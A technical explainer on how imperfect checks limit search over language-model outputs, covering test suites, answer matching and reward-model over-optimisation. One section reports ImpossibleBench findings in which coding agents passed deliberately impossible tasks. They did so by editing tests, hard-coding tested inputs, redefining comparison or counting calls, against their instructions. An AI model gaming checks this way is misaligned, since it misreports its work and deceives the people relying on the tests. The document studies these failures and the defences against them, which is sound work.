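If the final check takes little compute, it is better to run it on every candidate, as the circle-packing system does, so that exploits never become parents. A check that runs only at the end may reject all the leading candidates after the search has used all its compute on them. If the check takes a lot of compute, running it on each new best candidate limits how much of the search builds on exploits.

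### Searching on a smooth score

Even when an exact check is available, a different score can be useful for the search, because an exact check often returns only "yes" or "no" and so gives the search no direction. For the touching cylinders, the evaluator could have counted the pairs that touch, but two cylinders would then score the same whether they were a millimetre or a kilometre apart. Georgiev and colleagues instead used the distances between the cylinders' axes. Cylinders of radius 1 touch if their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the evaluator added up the squared differences from 2 for all pairs. Each small improvement lowers this total, and a total of zero would be a solution. Georgiev and colleagues found that continuous scores guided the search better in some cases, and that this one made it faster and more successful.

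For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reached a total of about 10⁻²³ in two hours. A total this small doesn't prove that an exact solution exists. For example, at x = 0 the two sides of the equation x² + 10⁻²³ = 0 differ by only 10⁻²³, but no real number solves it. A proof has to show that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. For instance, x² − 2 is negative at 1.414 and positive at 1.415, and because it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. Other mathematicians had already given such a proof for seven cylinders, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that similar methods would work on AlphaEvolve's arrangement.

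An approximate score led to a proof for kissing numbers, which count how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator placed a fixed number of spheres around the centre and added up how far each pair overlapped. Once this total was below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results were enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. In eleven dimensions, this raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

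The smooth score gives much less information when the search fails. With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve couldn't get the total below 0.003. This suggests that seven is the maximum, but the search may have missed a better arrangement, and whether eight cylinders can all touch is still an open question.

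## Test suites that cover only part of the requirement

A computed approximation can err in either direction, but a test suite whose tests are all correct can err only by accepting wrong programs. How much this harms a search depends on how often the model produces correct programs and how often it produces wrong ones that pass.

### Why accuracy falls as attempts increase

Suppose a search draws programs for one problem until one passes. Let p be the chance that a draw is correct, and e the chance that it is wrong but passes. (If f is the share of wrong draws that pass, as before, then e = f(1−p).)

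The odds of accepting a correct program rather than a wrong one are p to e on every attempt. As in the earlier resampling formula, an accepted program is therefore correct with probability

p/(p + e),

whatever the search budget. A program that passes on the hundredth attempt is exactly as trustworthy as one that passes on the first.

That is true of a single problem. Across a set of problems, accuracy among the accepted programs falls as the budget grows, because the problems that remain after many failures are mostly hard ones. Take an easy problem with p = 0.5 and e = 0.01, and a hard one with p = 0.01 and e = 0.02. For many such pairs, the averages are:

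| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct programs accepted per pair | Wrong programs accepted per pair | Accuracy among accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 94% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 85% |
| 100 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 66% |
| No limit | 1.31 | 0.69 | 66% |

Most of the gain from the first ten attempts comes from the easy problem. After that, nearly every new acceptance is for the hard problem, and two out of three are wrong.

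If wrong programs do no harm, the search should continue, since the number of correct programs keeps rising. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is six attempts per problem. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is three. A user who could recognise the hard problem would skip it in both cases. Limiting attempts is a crude substitute for recognising it, and works because repeated failure is evidence that a problem is hard.

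### The HumanEval and MBPP experiments

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks whose extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have many more tests. They used the original tests as the check and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended ones. They collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere's Command family.

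Some of the incorrect programs that passed had ordinary bugs. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B converted each one to a whole number, but it still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words correctly but dropped repeated ones. Other programs were too slow on large inputs.

Among programs that passed the tests, the share that were wrong rose almost linearly as models got weaker. For some models, this share was so large that even unlimited resampling couldn't have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed also tended to be worse code in other ways, breaking instructions about naming, line length and comments more often than correct programs did.

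Much of the difference between models comes from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, and on 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct, and the link between model strength and correctness was stronger on these tasks. The ceiling on resampling therefore depends on the tests as well as the model, and a weak model could gain much more from resampling with a thorough test suite.

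To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted solution a value of 1 if it was correct and a penalty between 0 and 8 if it was wrong. They replayed the 200 HumanEval samples per task in 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the calculation put no penalty on the attempts themselves. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. With low penalties, the best limit varied more between models. Accepted errors rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit for those models was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference.

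They also describe a simple model with easy and hard tasks, which shows how quickly failures change the odds. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per draw, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following probabilities for each attempt, provided that all earlier ones failed:

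| Attempt | Task is hard | Draw is correct and passes | Draw is wrong but passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

One failed attempt doubles the probability that the task is hard. By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than correct, so the search should stop after two attempts if the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one.

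### Do stronger models fool tests less?

Iyengar analysed the same HumanEval data and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs accepted rose almost perfectly in line with single-attempt accuracy. The same trend appeared on MBPP and on the public tests of CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems.

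The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right in 100 of 1,000 draws and the strong one in 900, and apply Iyengar's rates:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong but passing | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
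|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 900 | 13.5 | 12% |
| Strong | 900 | 100 | 31 | 3% |

The strong model writes far fewer wrong programs than the weak one, but those it writes are much more likely to pass the tests. This higher pass rate is probably because a strong model's wrong programs often fail only on unusual inputs, whereas a weak model's often fail on the simplest test.

Anyone who upgrades the generator but keeps the tests has to measure the error rate again, because a suite that rejected 98.5% of one model's wrong programs may reject only 69% of another's. On problems that the stronger model rarely solves, the higher error rate can also lower the ceiling. If both models have a 1% chance of producing a correct program, the ceiling is 40% at Vicuna's error rate and 3% at GPT-4o's. These error rates are benchmark averages, so the rates on rarely solved problems may differ.

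### Small budgets don't predict large ones

A test suite can also give a score, such as the share of tests passed, and the user can then choose the cut-off for accepting an output. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse this more general case in *ROC-n-reroll*. They use the *ROC curve*, which plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted at every possible cut-off. They prove that for a given problem, this curve and the model's single-draw accuracy fully determine the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N.

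As the budget grows, both methods approach the same limit, which depends on the curve near its origin, where the cut-off is so strict that almost nothing passes. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, the limit is

mp/(mp + 1 − p).

Results at small budgets depend on the other end of the curve, where the cut-off rejects only the worst outputs, so they are weak evidence about results at large budgets.

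For example, suppose a tenth of the outputs are correct, and two scorers each have a lenient cut-off that accepts every correct output and half of the wrong ones. Resampling is then 18% accurate with either scorer, so a trial at this cut-off would show no difference between them. Each scorer also has a strict cut-off that accepts half of the correct outputs. If the first scorer's strict cut-off accepts 0.1% of the wrong outputs, accuracy rises to 98%. If the second's accepts 20%, accuracy reaches only 22%.

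Dorner and colleagues confirmed the main results using language models as verifiers on mathematics problems. The strictest cut-off a test suite allows is passing every test. Once the user requires that, only better tests can raise the ceiling on accuracy. Best-of-N has the same ceiling because it can only choose at random among the programs that pass every test.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

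In mathematics, checking the final answer against an answer key amounts to running a single test, and a solution with faulty reasoning can pass it.

A model can get some answers right by luck. Every answer in the AIME, an American school competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If a model truly solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise guesses at random, only about one in eleven of its correct answers comes from a real solution. Someone who resamples until the answer matches will still count the problem as solved.

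In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers. The readers rejected those with missing essential steps, unjustified assumptions, misunderstood concepts or substantial calculation errors. One rejected solution assumed three values of an unknown function and derived the right answer from them.

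The solutions came from Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models, and in some experiments a reward model picked the best of up to 256 samples. Both answer accuracy and hand-graded accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, but the gap between them remained. Flawed solutions were more common on harder problems. The general-purpose Llama models also produced them more often than the Qwen models trained for mathematics. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower share of flawed solutions than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

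Wang and colleagues also found that coverage, as measured by answer matching, was far above the accuracy of the reward model's choices. Hand grading narrowed the gap considerably, because many of the extra "solved" problems had only flawed solutions. This is consistent with the two-problem example above, since accepted errors are most common on the problems that a search adds last.

The study is small, with 90 AIME problems and 100 from each of two other collections, and it didn't include models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Its standard is also strict, because a solution it rejects for leaving out steps may still rest on a correct argument. Flawed solutions with correct answers don't matter to someone who only needs the number, but they do matter to someone who wants a proof or plans to use the solutions as training data.

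### Tests that reject correct programs

In practice, tests often reject correct outputs too, although the discussion so far has assumed that every correct output passes. Stroebl and colleagues left out 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Their experiment therefore has almost no false rejections by design, though they report that including these tasks made no significant difference.

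False rejections do the most harm when few attempts are allowed. In an example from Iyengar, a language model judged a software agent's code changes. With one attempt per issue, discarding every change rated below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a correct change that had been rejected. With four or more attempts, a strict cut-off was the better choice.

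More attempts don't help if the tests reject every correct program. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but leave open whether it happens in practice. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 suggests that it may. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues whose tests people had reviewed. OpenAI examined 138 issues that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the other tests are sound. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and judged about 30% of its tasks broken.

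A flawed test can reject only some correct solutions, such as those that word an error message differently. The search can then keep sampling until it finds a correct solution that passes. But if a test requires the wrong result, no correct program can pass, so p and the ceiling p/(p + e) are both zero. The search then returns either nothing or a wrong program, and a larger budget makes a wrong program more likely.

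SWE-bench also accepts some wrong solutions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite a finding that agents passed the tests with incorrect code changes on 5.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite. These figures count only issues where an incorrect change is known to have passed, so they could rise as people test more agents. Zhu and colleagues report that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. A small error rate can have this effect if the leading systems have similar scores.

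Their review also found that τ-bench counts an empty response as a success on tasks where customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. As a result, an agent that always returns nothing succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

### When the generator can see the tests

Stroebl and colleagues drew each program independently, so the incorrect programs that passed the tests came from blind search. Coding agents can usually open the test files, which lets them aim their code at the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often they do this by deliberately setting p to zero.

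Zhong and colleagues took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In a *one-off* change, a single test requires the wrong result. For example, the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. In a *conflicting* change, the suite keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. They prompted agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore violates the instructions. To make sure of this on SWE-bench, they removed every task whose changed tests could be passed by either the original human fix or an empty change.

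GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. In addition to editing tests, OpenAI's models wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined comparison, or counted how often the tests called a function so that the function could return different answers to the same input.

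These rates are too high to apply to ordinary tasks, where an agent can often pass the tests honestly. They apply better to tasks the agent can't solve, which are also the tasks that remain after a long search. The rates come from 2025 models, and newer models may behave differently.

Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strict prompt in place of a loose one, conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%; o3 fell from over 85% to 33% |
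| Strict prompt in place of a loose one, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 55% to 50% |
| Several submissions with feedback in place of one, average of all models | Cheating rose from 33% to 38%; honest passes on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83% |
| Option to flag the task for a person, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%; o3 fell from 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

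The loosest prompt instructed the agent to pass all the tests, while the strictest instructed it to report faulty tests and not to shape the code around them. Performance on the original tasks did not differ significantly between the two prompts. But even a 1% cheating rate can matter in a search. If each run on an impossible task had an independent 1% chance of cheating, 100 runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false pass.

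Unlike a better prompt, the option to flag a task gives the agent a way to finish without passing the tests. A search that samples until an output passes has no such option unless the user adds one. A simple version is to set aside any problem flagged in several runs and have a person read its tests before drawing more samples for it.

### Hiding the tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. An honest programmer can learn details from the tests that the instructions leave out, such as the exact name of a function. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing special cases or redefining comparisons.

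A search can show the agent some tests and hide others. The agent can use the visible tests while it writes the program, and the search accepts the program only if it also passes the hidden ones. A program with special cases for the visible inputs will usually fail the hidden tests.

Hidden tests don't remove the errors that Stroebl and colleagues found, since a generator with no information about a suite can still produce a program that fails only on untested inputs. The tests also stay hidden only if the search returns little information about them, because an agent can learn from detailed feedback, as in the earlier example of the hidden labels.

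### Generating more tests

Adding tests raises the ceiling by lowering e. In the hard problem with p = 0.01 and e = 0.02, tests that catch nine out of ten accepted errors raise the ceiling from 33% to 83%. If they also reject a fifth of the correct programs, the ceiling is still 80%. A few false rejections are therefore worth accepting to catch most of the errors, as long as the budget allows more attempts.

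Few projects have people to write that many tests, so the obvious step is to have a language model write them. Stroebl and colleagues used only human-written tests, and warn that generated ones may reject correct programs and widen the gap between weak and strong models. The risk grows with the size of the suite. If each generated test has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a suite of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one wrong test. If that test requires a wrong result, no correct program can pass the suite, as in ImpossibleBench, where the tasks are deliberately made impossible.

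Allowing a program to fail one or two tests would avoid this, but it would also let through programs that fail on a genuine edge case. Another approach is to generate many programs and tests and look for agreement between them. This filters out random mistakes in either, but not a misunderstanding of the instructions shared by both, which is likely when the same model writes them. Zhu and colleagues recommend having people check the tests and measuring how much of the code the tests run. This can reveal code that no test reaches, but a test can run a faulty line without using an input that exposes the fault.

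### Testing rules instead of examples

A *property-based test* does not need expected answers. It runs the program on many generated inputs and checks each result against a rule that every correct result must satisfy. For the sorting program, the rules are that the result is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. Only a correctly sorted list satisfies both rules, so a wrong result on any generated list will fail.

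Most programs don't have such a complete set of rules. For a program that compresses files, a natural rule is that decompressing the result gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies this rule. If a slow but trusted version of the program exists, a test can instead compare the two on generated inputs. This is one form of *fuzz testing*, and it suits searches that try to make existing code faster.

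The choice of inputs matters more than their number. The program that sorts only the first ten numbers passes a million tests if no list is longer than ten. If the lengths are spread evenly from 1 to 100, it fails about 90% of the tests. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero passes. They found that KernelBench, which tests generated code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its fuzz tests weren't thorough enough.

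A program that fails on a share q of the generated inputs passes n random tests with probability (1−q)^n. If q is 1%, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests but only about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000. A search can therefore run 100 tests on each candidate and then 1,000 new ones on the winner, which may reveal an error that the first 100 missed.

Random inputs are much worse at catching bugs that affect only rare cases. A program that fails on one input in a million passes 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. If the search also rewards speed, it may favour such a program, because leaving out the code for a rare case can make a program faster. Users therefore need to add known edge cases by hand, such as an empty list or the largest allowed number.

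### Keeping some tests out of the search

A test suite used to choose which programs a search accepts cannot also measure how many of those programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the errors in their accepted programs if they had also used the original tests to measure correctness. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) searches for programs with filters of different strengths, including LiveCodeBench's public tests, its private tests, and both together. It also uses the combined suite to measure correctness, so any program that passes this strongest filter counts as correct by definition.

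A separate set of tests gives a real estimate of the remaining errors only while the search doesn't use it. If a program fails the separate set and the user resumes the search until another one passes, those tests have become part of the check. The larger suite catches more errors, but measuring the ones it misses then takes new tests or a person who reads the code.

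## Learned scorers

Nobody can write a test suite for a criterion such as "explains the diagnosis clearly", and good tests are often missing even for code. The usual substitute is a learned scorer, but its errors are harder for a person to find than a missing test case.

### How a learned scorer produces a number

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. Its training data are comparisons, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 as

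1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of two points corresponds to an 88% chance that the first answer wins. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score has meaning only next to another score.

A step-level scorer rates unfinished solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) uses two kinds. A *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps and predicts whether each step is correct. An *outcome value model* estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. The two models can disagree about a step that is correct but leads to a calculation the generator usually gets wrong.

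A language-model judge follows written instructions and needs no training of its own. The judge in Brown and colleagues' search for bijections gave each program three scores between 0 and 1. The first was 0 if the program cheated by listing both sets and pairing the objects by position. The second measured whether the code did what its description claimed, and the third rewarded simplicity. The judge also wrote reasons and suggestions, which went into the prompt for later programs, so a mistaken judgement could make those programs worse as well as distort the ranking.

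All these scores depend on features of the text that tend to accompany quality, so their errors are correlated across outputs that share those features. If a reward model gives half a point for a tidy explanation, every output with one gets the half point, whether or not the explanation is right. The training data also constrain the score only for outputs like those they contain. If no training answer was longer than a page, the data don't determine how to score a ten-page answer. A strong search returns unusual outputs, where the training data support the score least.

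### The gold-model experiments

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They used 90% of these pairs to train the smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, that guided the search.

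Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N follows from N by the formula given earlier. Measured from the level of a single draw, the winners' average gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

with α and β fitted for each small reward model. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), which is where quality peaks. Quality returns to its starting level at d = α/β. That is twice the distance, and therefore four times the KL. Since KL grows with the logarithm of N, the fall is slow. Suppose quality peaks at a KL of 4 nats:

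| N | KL (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 83% |
| 147 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0% |

With this curve, stopping at ten draws loses more than going on to a thousand.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches with N up to 1,000, then tested its prediction for a search with N = 60,000. They found that β fell smoothly as the scorer got larger. The size of the generator mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same KL. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

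The gold model is also a learned scorer, so these curves measure how far one model departs from another. They leave out any difference between the raters' choices and what people really want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their small reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion, and N goes up to 8,192. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score at any budget. This score grew roughly as the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well, and slightly better in one of the noisy-label settings, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the square-root form.

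A simple argument explains the slow growth. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any other answer. If a share p of those answers is relevant to a new prompt, a search can at most pick the best of about 2pM answers. With normally distributed quality, the best of k answers exceeds the average by at most √(2 log k) standard deviations, so squaring the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), which makes the useful N roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons. Calculating an actual N would require a value for p, which they treat as a stylised quantity.

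### Why the tail of the errors matters

The curve d(α − βd) describes what happened in one set-up, but it doesn't explain why quality falls with some scorers and keeps rising in the Gaussian example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) traced the difference to how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. When two independent heavy-tailed numbers have an unusually large sum, one is probably extreme and the other ordinary. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality isn't, an extreme score therefore usually means an extreme error and ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues proved this for outputs that pass a rising cut-off, and they proved a related result for training with a KL penalty.

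Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, apply the idea to best-of-N. Let u be an output's score rank between 0 and 1, as in the derivation of the KL formula, and let Q(u) be the average quality of outputs at that rank. The winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), so its average quality is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

They credit the identity to earlier work and derive several consequences from it. Only the ranks matter, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect. If Q never falls as u rises, a bigger budget never lowers quality. If Q rises to a peak and then falls, V(N) can too, but V(N) never changes direction more often than Q. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current best, so at a budget of N the top 1/N of the ranks matters most.

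For example, suppose an output's quality equals its rank by score, scaled from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% by score are worthless. This scorer puts 98% of random pairs in the right order, and most evaluations would rate it as excellent. If a search draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected quality is N/(N+1) × 0.99^(N+1), which is 0.49 for one draw, 0.81 for ten, 0.36 for a hundred and almost zero for a thousand.

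The shape of the error determines what happens to Q at the top. Suppose half of all outputs are correct, and the score is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. An output with score s is then either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The share of correct outputs at that score depends on how much likelier the smaller error is:

- With Gaussian errors of variance 1, the smaller error is e^(s − 1/2) times as likely, and this ratio grows without limit.
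- With Laplace errors, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|error|), the ratio is e, about 2.72, at every score above 1.
- With a heavy-tailed Student-t error, the ratio shrinks toward 1, and a high score stops being evidence of anything.

| Score | Correct, Gaussian error | Correct, Laplace error | Correct, Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
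| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches 100% in the Gaussian case and 73% in the Laplace case. In the Student-t case it falls back toward 50%, the same as choosing at random. Gui, Shao and colleagues calculate that the best N for this Student-t example is 11.

They also prove that a small fraction of heavy-tailed errors is enough to return quality to the random level as the search budget grows, even if the rest are Gaussian. If one score in a million has such an error, a search with N = 1,000 will almost never encounter one. A measured curve therefore cannot rule out a fall in quality at budgets larger than those tested.

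### Errors that are largest on bad outputs

These limits assume that the error doesn't depend on quality. Suppose that correct outputs score 1 plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, while wrong outputs score 0 plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2. Half of the outputs are again correct. In a pair with one of each, the correct output scores higher 67% of the time, so best-of-2 selects a correct output 59% of the time, which is better than chance. But only 1.5% of outputs that score 5 are correct, because that score is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for wrong outputs and 4 above the mean for correct ones. A search with a large budget mostly selects from such high scores, so nearly every output it selects is wrong.

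The search ends up far below random choice even without heavy-tailed errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are Gaussian and their spread depends on quality, selection converges on the quality level where the spread is widest. This could plausibly happen with a real scorer, since an output can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right, and the training data may contain few examples of each kind of wrong output.

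### Tests on simulated and real scorers

Gui, Shao and colleagues first checked the theory on 162 simulated combinations of quality distribution, error type and correlation between score and quality, with N up to 512. In 54 of these, quality was bounded and evenly spread, as the theory assumes. Quality peaked and then fell in 24 of the 54, always with strongly heavy-tailed errors. It never fell with Gaussian errors, and it levelled off with Laplace errors. With the mildest Student-t error, it was still rising at N = 512, although under the theory it must eventually fall.

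A higher correlation delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. In six of 12 further simulations, the errors were largest on bad outputs, and quality fell in four of those six. In the worst of the four, quality ended below that of a random choice. In another, quality fell even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

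These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they can't show which errors real scorers make. Kwa and colleagues had used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, to score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also ran an optimiser that altered texts to raise the score. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the probability of Llama writing that text is about e^−1340, so a best-of-N search would in practice never draw it.

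However, a normal distribution of scores is only weak evidence that a scorer is reliable, because the scores can still have little to do with correctness. Starling 7B-alpha is also one of the scorers that did badly in the code experiments described below.

In a controlled test on mathematics, Gui, Shao and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then scored the same answers with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported fall with any of them. When they received only the answer, accuracy with one of them, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at N = 4 and then fell 6.0 percentage points by N = 256.

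The missing question is probably not the whole cause, and an unfamiliar input format may be enough to make a scorer's top-ranked answers worse. Removing the question also put the answer where the user's message normally goes. When the researchers kept the normal format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the peak moved to N = 96 and the later loss shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. A preference for length doesn't explain the failure either, because Tulu's highest-scoring answers in the failing set-up were shorter than the others. They were also less likely to contain a marked final answer.

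The broadest test used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and code), giving 65 pairs of reward model and task. Each prompt had 32 answers from four language models. In 59 pairs, the four highest-scoring answers were correct more often than the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, the code benchmark with extended tests.

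Only one of the six exceptions, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly rose and then fell. It was best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points by N = 32. Three others clearly made selection worse from the second draw on. At N = 32, Nemotron-340B had lost 7.6 points, Starling-7B 16.5 and InternLM2-7B 17.1. The evidence for the remaining two is weaker.

The wrong programs at the top of these rankings were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without a syntax error, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. These correlations don't show that any one of these features raised the score.

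All six scorers also ranked ordinary programs poorly. None ordered more than 54% of pairs correctly, and four were below 50%. A simple test of ranking accuracy would have detected the problem almost as reliably as the new measure of the top of the ranking, and Gui, Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the two as predictors. They found no scorer in these data that was good in general and bad only at the top. Results also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top choices were correct 13.0 points more often than average among Llama's programs, but 12.7 points less often among Claude 3 Haiku's.

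### Is over-optimisation inevitable?

Searching harder against an imperfect reward model lowers quality only if the model is too optimistic about the outputs it scores highest. Papers on reward models often treat an eventual fall in quality as a general rule. Aouad and colleagues write that driving the score of an imperfect reward model upward "eventually drives expected gold reward downward", but their own proof contains a counterexample. It uses a scorer that gives each answer its expected quality given all the comparisons. This scorer is imperfect because the data are limited, but the winning answers' average score always equals their average quality. As the search gets stronger, quality can therefore level off but can't fall.

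The 65 pairs suggest that current scorers often avoid this at modest budgets. But a search with N = 32 mostly tests the top 3% of the ranking. If one output in 1,000 is an exploit, as in the earlier example, only 3% of such searches will include one. AlphaEvolve and similar systems evaluate thousands of programs and learn from the scores, so the result doesn't extend to them.

Other experiments do find a fall in accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used OASST, an older reward model, to search answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested four reward models on GSM8K with N up to 256 and found no fall that could be distinguished from chance. Both studies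 tested the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B. Yu, Wu and Block report that accuracy rose and then fell with it, while Gui, Shao and colleagues measured a loss of 0.7 points that could be chance. The two studies used different generators and budgets, and the Eurus result suggests that the generator alone could explain the disagreement.

A fall is therefore common enough to test for, but calling it inevitable is too strong. The test has to use the same generator, scorer and kind of task as the search, and a budget at least as large.

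### Scorers that prune unfinished solutions

Best-of-N uses the scorer once, at the end, but a guided search uses it at every step, so a scoring error can remove a good solution before it is complete. In the version Yu, Li and Wang tested, the generator writes K partial solutions, the scorer ranks them, and the search keeps the best b. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each, and the loop repeats until b solutions are finished.

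A search has many early steps, and any of them can discard every solution that could still succeed. If each selection has a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the chance that one survives ten selections is about 60%.

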